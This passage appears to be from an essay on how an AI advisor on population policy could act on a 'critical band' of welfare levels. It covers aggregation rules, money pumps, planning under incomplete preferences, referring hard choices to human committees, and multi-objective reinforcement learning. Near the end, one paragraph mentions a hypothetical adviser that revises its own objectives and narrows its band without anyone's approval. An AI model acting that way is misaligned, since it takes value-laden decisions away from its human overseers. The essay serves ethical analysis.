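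Averaging restores a complete ranking, because an option's average value over the band equals its value at the midpoint, 4. Unequal weights could give a different level, but still only one, so averaging defeats the purpose of a band for anyone who adopted it because no single level seemed right. A system that averages doesn't need step 3, since an option that is best at 4 can't be worse than another option at every level in the band.

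The worst-case rule similarly makes the system act as though 8 were the critical level, because each extra person counts for least when c is 8 and so every policy has its lowest value there. But this result depends on how we scale the utilities. Suppose we measure each policy by its improvement over C at each critical level. A is then worth 200 + 50c, B is worth 450 and D is worth 320 + 25c. Their lowest values are 200, 450 and 320, so the worst-case rule now selects B. The partial ranking is the same on both scales, so it gives no reason to prefer either scale.

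Minimising regret doesn't have this problem, because the subtraction cancels out when we compare two options at the same critical level, though multiplying one function's values by a constant can still make a difference. Its weakness is that the choice between two options can depend on which others are available. If the government withdraws A, the largest regret for B falls to 70 while D's remains 130, so the system switches from D to B although neither has changed. When there are only two options, minimising regret always gives the same answer as averaging. If lotteries are available, the system prefers a lottery with a 37.5% chance of A and a 62.5% chance of B to D, because the lottery's largest regret is 93.75.

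All three rules can also bring back a conclusion the band was meant to avoid. Suppose the system must add either five people at −10 or 100 people at 3.

| Addition | c = 0 | c = 4 | c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people at −10 | −50 | −70 | −90 |
| 100 people at 3 | 300 | −100 | −500 |

The band avoids the Sadistic Conclusion because it doesn't rank the five bad lives above the 100 good ones. But the bad lives have a higher worst-case value and a higher average, and their largest regret is 350, against 410 for the good lives. The system would therefore create the people with bad lives under any of the three rules. A designer who finds this unacceptable has to prevent it in step 4, for example by forbidding the system to create lives below 0 when a remaining option avoids doing so. Bader's constraint against creating miserable lives has the same purpose. It restricts choice, so it doesn't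 imply that the other option is better.

### Losing out through a series of permissible choices

A further difficulty is that a system that may choose any undominated option can make a series of permitted choices that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose the government has adopted A and an official proposes replacing it with B. The two are incomparable, so the system may agree. Another official then proposes replacing B with A−, under which 100 people would live at 19.5. A− is worth 1,950 − 100c, less than B when c is below 6 and more when c is above 6, so the system may agree again. It has now moved from A to A−, which has the same population size but leaves everyone half a unit worse off, making it 50 units worse at every critical level.

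Philosophers call such a series a *money pump*, because an exploiter could profit by trading with the agent. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley credits this version to a 1997 suggestion by Chang and notes that Gustafsson discussed it in a 2022 book, which argues that rationality requires complete preferences. Writers on AI safety argue instead that a sufficiently advanced AI system would avoid such losses and therefore behave as if it maximised a single utility function.

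Thornley replies that the system's preferences don't require it to trade A for B or B for A−. It can avoid ending up with A− by following a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, it would refuse A− and keep B, which is consistent with its preferences because it doesn't prefer A− to B. Thornley proves that this policy never requires a system to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will face, and it can predict its own later choices.

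Defenders of the money-pump argument can object that A is no longer available when the system chooses between B and A−. If only the remaining options matter, the system may choose A−, just as it could if it had started with B. This objection somewhat weakens the claim that the policy is *rational*. It matters less to a designer, who only needs to know whether a system can record its choices and follow the policy.

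A system's recommendations can lead to a worse outcome even without an exploiter or a series of swaps. Suppose it advises two regions, one after the other. The first must choose between A and B, and the system recommends A. The second must choose between 100 people at 20 and 150 people at 14. These options tie at a critical level of 2, so they are also incomparable, and the system recommends the larger population. Each recommendation is permissible on its own, but together they produce 250 people with a total welfare of 4,100. Recommending B to the first region and the smaller population to the second would also have produced 250 people, but with a total welfare of 4,250.

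A record of past choices would prevent this loss. After recommending A to the first region, the system would detect that choosing the larger population in the second region would give a worse combined result than one it had turned down. But two copies of the system without a shared record could still cause the loss together, as could a single system after its memory was cleared. Government departments that consult the same model separately would face the same risk unless they shared their decisions.

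### Would planning ahead close the gaps?

Refusing every change that isn't an improvement doesn't solve the problem either, because the system may miss gains. Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* gives an example of two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with each. They therefore refuse to switch from mushroom to anchovy, or from anchovy to pepperoni, even though making both changes would give them a pizza they both prefer.

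Before any offers arrive, they could agree that one will sometimes give up the veto on the first change and the other will sometimes do so on the second. With the right probabilities, they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to commit in advance to more complete ones. The policies have the same structure, with A− in place of mushroom, A in place of pepperoni and B in place of anchovy.

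Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several weaknesses in the argument. It requires both people to expect the same offers. It also assumes, oddly, that they think about the future when they make the agreement but not when they consider each trade.

An agent that looks ahead at every choice doesn't need such an agreement. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. At each choice, the agent picks any plan that is still acceptable, unless another still-acceptable plan beat it at an earlier stage. In the example with A, B and A−, the possible plans are to keep A, to switch to B and stop, or to continue to A−. Continuing to A− is worse than keeping A, so the rule excludes it from the start. If the agent instead begins with A− and knows that offers of B and then A will follow, the rule excludes staying with A−.

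Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule neither accept a sure loss nor pass up a sure gain. Under uncertainty, the result holds for agents who make a new plan at each step, provided that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it. The result holds without this condition for agents who use backward induction, working out their last choices first. The proofs represent an agent's preferences by a set of utility functions paired with probabilities, so they suit a system that uses expected multi-utility. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, also argues that an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still choose rationally over time.

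The remaining worry is that such an agent will behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict what it will choose, but it could just as permissibly have walked towards the water. Its final choice doesn't reveal which plans were open to it at the start. Petersen also proves that when agents face options they hadn't foreseen, their past choices can settle only a limited number of comparisons, so some gaps in their preferences always remain.

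For population policies, this means that incomplete preferences affect behaviour less than one might expect. If the system compares whole plans and can randomise between them, every undominated plan is best at some critical level in the band. An observer could therefore explain the system's choices by a single level, whichever of these plans it follows. The incompleteness means only that the system could have chosen a plan that fits a different level. A band won't keep a system undecided throughout a long series of connected choices, if that is what its designer wants.

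These replies don't fully cover someone who gives up Independence as well as completeness, such as Lederman's consumer with her apples and oranges. According to Thornley, Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't show that she would lose out. But Petersen's results under uncertainty don't show that she is safe, since any ranking based on a set of utility functions satisfies Independence. She could still make a plan at the outset and keep to it even if she later prefers to deviate. This works whatever her preferences are, as long as the plan was good when she made it.

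### Leaving the choice to people

The system could refer the choice between A and B to people instead of using a rule. Chang has proposed a design of this kind for options that are on a par. *The Parity Model* (Oxford Faculty of Law) describes a one-year project, led by Chang, to build simplified versions. In its main example, a recruitment system that finds two candidates on a par reports a hard choice to the hiring committee. The committee decides which values matter most in the case, and its answer also changes how the system evaluates later candidates. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* (Cheng) reports a February 2025 talk in which Chang argued more broadly that AI design embeds mistakes about human values.

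In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that tossing a coin is permissible when options are incomparable in her narrower sense, when the agent is uncertain which is better, or when it is indeterminate which is better. She thinks it is never permissible simply because two options are on a par. On this view, an AI system may toss a coin between A and B if Broome is right that the critical level is vague, but not if A and B are on a par.

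Wang, who argued that optimising agents can't recognise hard choices, puts more emphasis on the stakes. Picking at random between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona seems appropriate, but Sartre's student shouldn't pick at random between staying with his mother and going to war. A choice that determines who will exist is more like the student's choice than the choice of holiday, so this view also gives a reason to ask people.

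If we apply Chang's proposal to the critical band, one decision can settle many later cases. Suppose a committee chooses A over B because it decides that extra lives should count for less. The system should then drop the critical levels below 5, since B is better than A at those levels. With a band from 5 to 8, A is also better than D, and the smaller population is better in the second region. If the committee had instead chosen B because it thought extra lives should count for more, the new band would run from 0 to 5 and B would be better than D.

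Each answer narrows the band, and after enough of them the system will have something close to a single critical level. If the committee's views are unsettled, its early answers could have gone either way, and that level will depend partly on which questions happened to come first. The system should therefore narrow the band only when people endorse a general reason for their choice. If they pick A only because somebody has to decide, it should record the choice and leave the band unchanged.

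The burden of referral depends on how often two policies are incomparable. This happens when the larger population has higher total welfare, but by less than 8 units per extra person. For a country of 50 million people, a difference of 500,000 in population makes policies incomparable over a range of 4 million units, or 0.08 per head. If lives are typically worth 15 or 20, few policies will differ by so little, so most choices won't need a referral. A difference of 10 million people widens the range to 1.6 per head, and the effects of a major reform could easily fall within it. Referrals would probably be common for policies on family size or the distant future and rare for policies that barely affect how many people will live.

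Whether a system should refer hard choices to people also depends on how quickly it must decide. Wang points out that a self-driving car may face many hard choices, and that handing them all to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and create serious hazards. The same probably applies to algorithmic trading and to some medical and military uses. Population policies take years to prepare, so waiting weeks for a committee would do little harm. The bigger danger is that officials who receive too many referrals will approve whatever option the system lists first.

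Wang also discusses a third possibility, in which the system resolves the choice by deliberating and revising its own objectives, as people sometimes do. No known technology allows this in a way comparable to human deliberation, and Wang takes no final position on whether to develop it. A population adviser with this ability could narrow its own band, and so change which lives count as worth adding, without anyone's approval.

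### The harm that extra people can hide

Permission to choose any undominated option becomes more dangerous as populations grow. In an earlier example, 50 extra people at 5 could hide a loss of up to 250 units. In general, n extra people at a welfare level u inside the band can hide any total loss below nu, because their lives add nu to the outcome's value when c is 0. The limit is proportional to the number of extra people:

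| Extra people at 5 | Total loss they can hide (just under) | Loss for each of the 100 people in A |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 50 |

With 400 extra people, everyone in A could fall from 20 almost to a neutral life, and with 1,000 they could fall almost to −30, a terrible life. Under the band, neither result would be worse than A. Someone who wanted to harm a group could therefore get a harmful policy through step 3 by combining it with measures that raise the birth rate.

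The rules for step 4 offer different amounts of protection. The worst-case rule, in its original form, rejects all these policies because extra lives at 5 count against an outcome when c is 8. Averaging accepts a loss of up to one unit for each extra person, so 1,000 people at 5 could justify taking 10 units from everyone in A. This loss is smaller than the loss the band can hide, but both grow in proportion to the number of extra people.

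A designer could limit how much a policy may take from people who will exist whatever the government does. Like the ban on creating bad lives, this limit would restrict the system's choices without changing its ranking. It would protect people alive today but do little for people in the distant future, because different policies lead to different people being born, and after a few generations there may be almost nobody who would exist under every option.

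### Multi-objective reinforcement learning

Engineers already have methods that can carry out step 3. In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy, a rule for acting in each situation, by trying to obtain reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses several kinds of reward at once. Wang notes that some of its methods compute the *Pareto front*, the set of policies that can't do better on one objective without doing worse on another.

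Wang describes a study of liver transplants that used a Pareto front, but with simulation rather than reinforcement learning. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for allocating livers in the United States. Sharing organs more widely gives the sickest patients better access but lengthens transport. The researchers recorded total deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances. They identified the rules that others beat on every measure and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

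To use such a method with a critical band, an engineer needs only two objectives, an option's value at each end of the band. For the band from 0 to 8, these are T and T − 8N. The Pareto front then contains exactly the options that remain after step 3, including D. An engineer might instead train one policy for each of many critical levels and collect the results. That would find A and B but miss D, because D is not best at any level. An engineer who chooses between these algorithms can therefore be choosing between maximality and Levi's rule without knowing it.

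If the objectives are the two ends of the band, the front also avoids Wang's complaint about ties and gaps, because options with the same pair of values are equally good and options on the front with different pairs are incomparable. Wang suggests a similar approach, in which an agent has several reward models that weigh its objectives slightly differently. The agent would prefer an option only when all the models agreed, and would treat disagreement as a sign of a hard choice. A critical band would need only two such models. Wang doesn't test whether the proposal is technically feasible.

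These methods leave the ethical content to the engineer, who has to supply a measure of lifetime welfare, the ends of the critical band and a rule for choosing from the front. In self-driving cars, as Wang notes, engineers set the weights for safety, comfort and progress by testing which values make the car drive reliably, and nobody claims that the results are defensible ethical judgements. Tests of this kind couldn't validate a critical band, because no observation of a policy's results would show whether the extra people made the outcome better.
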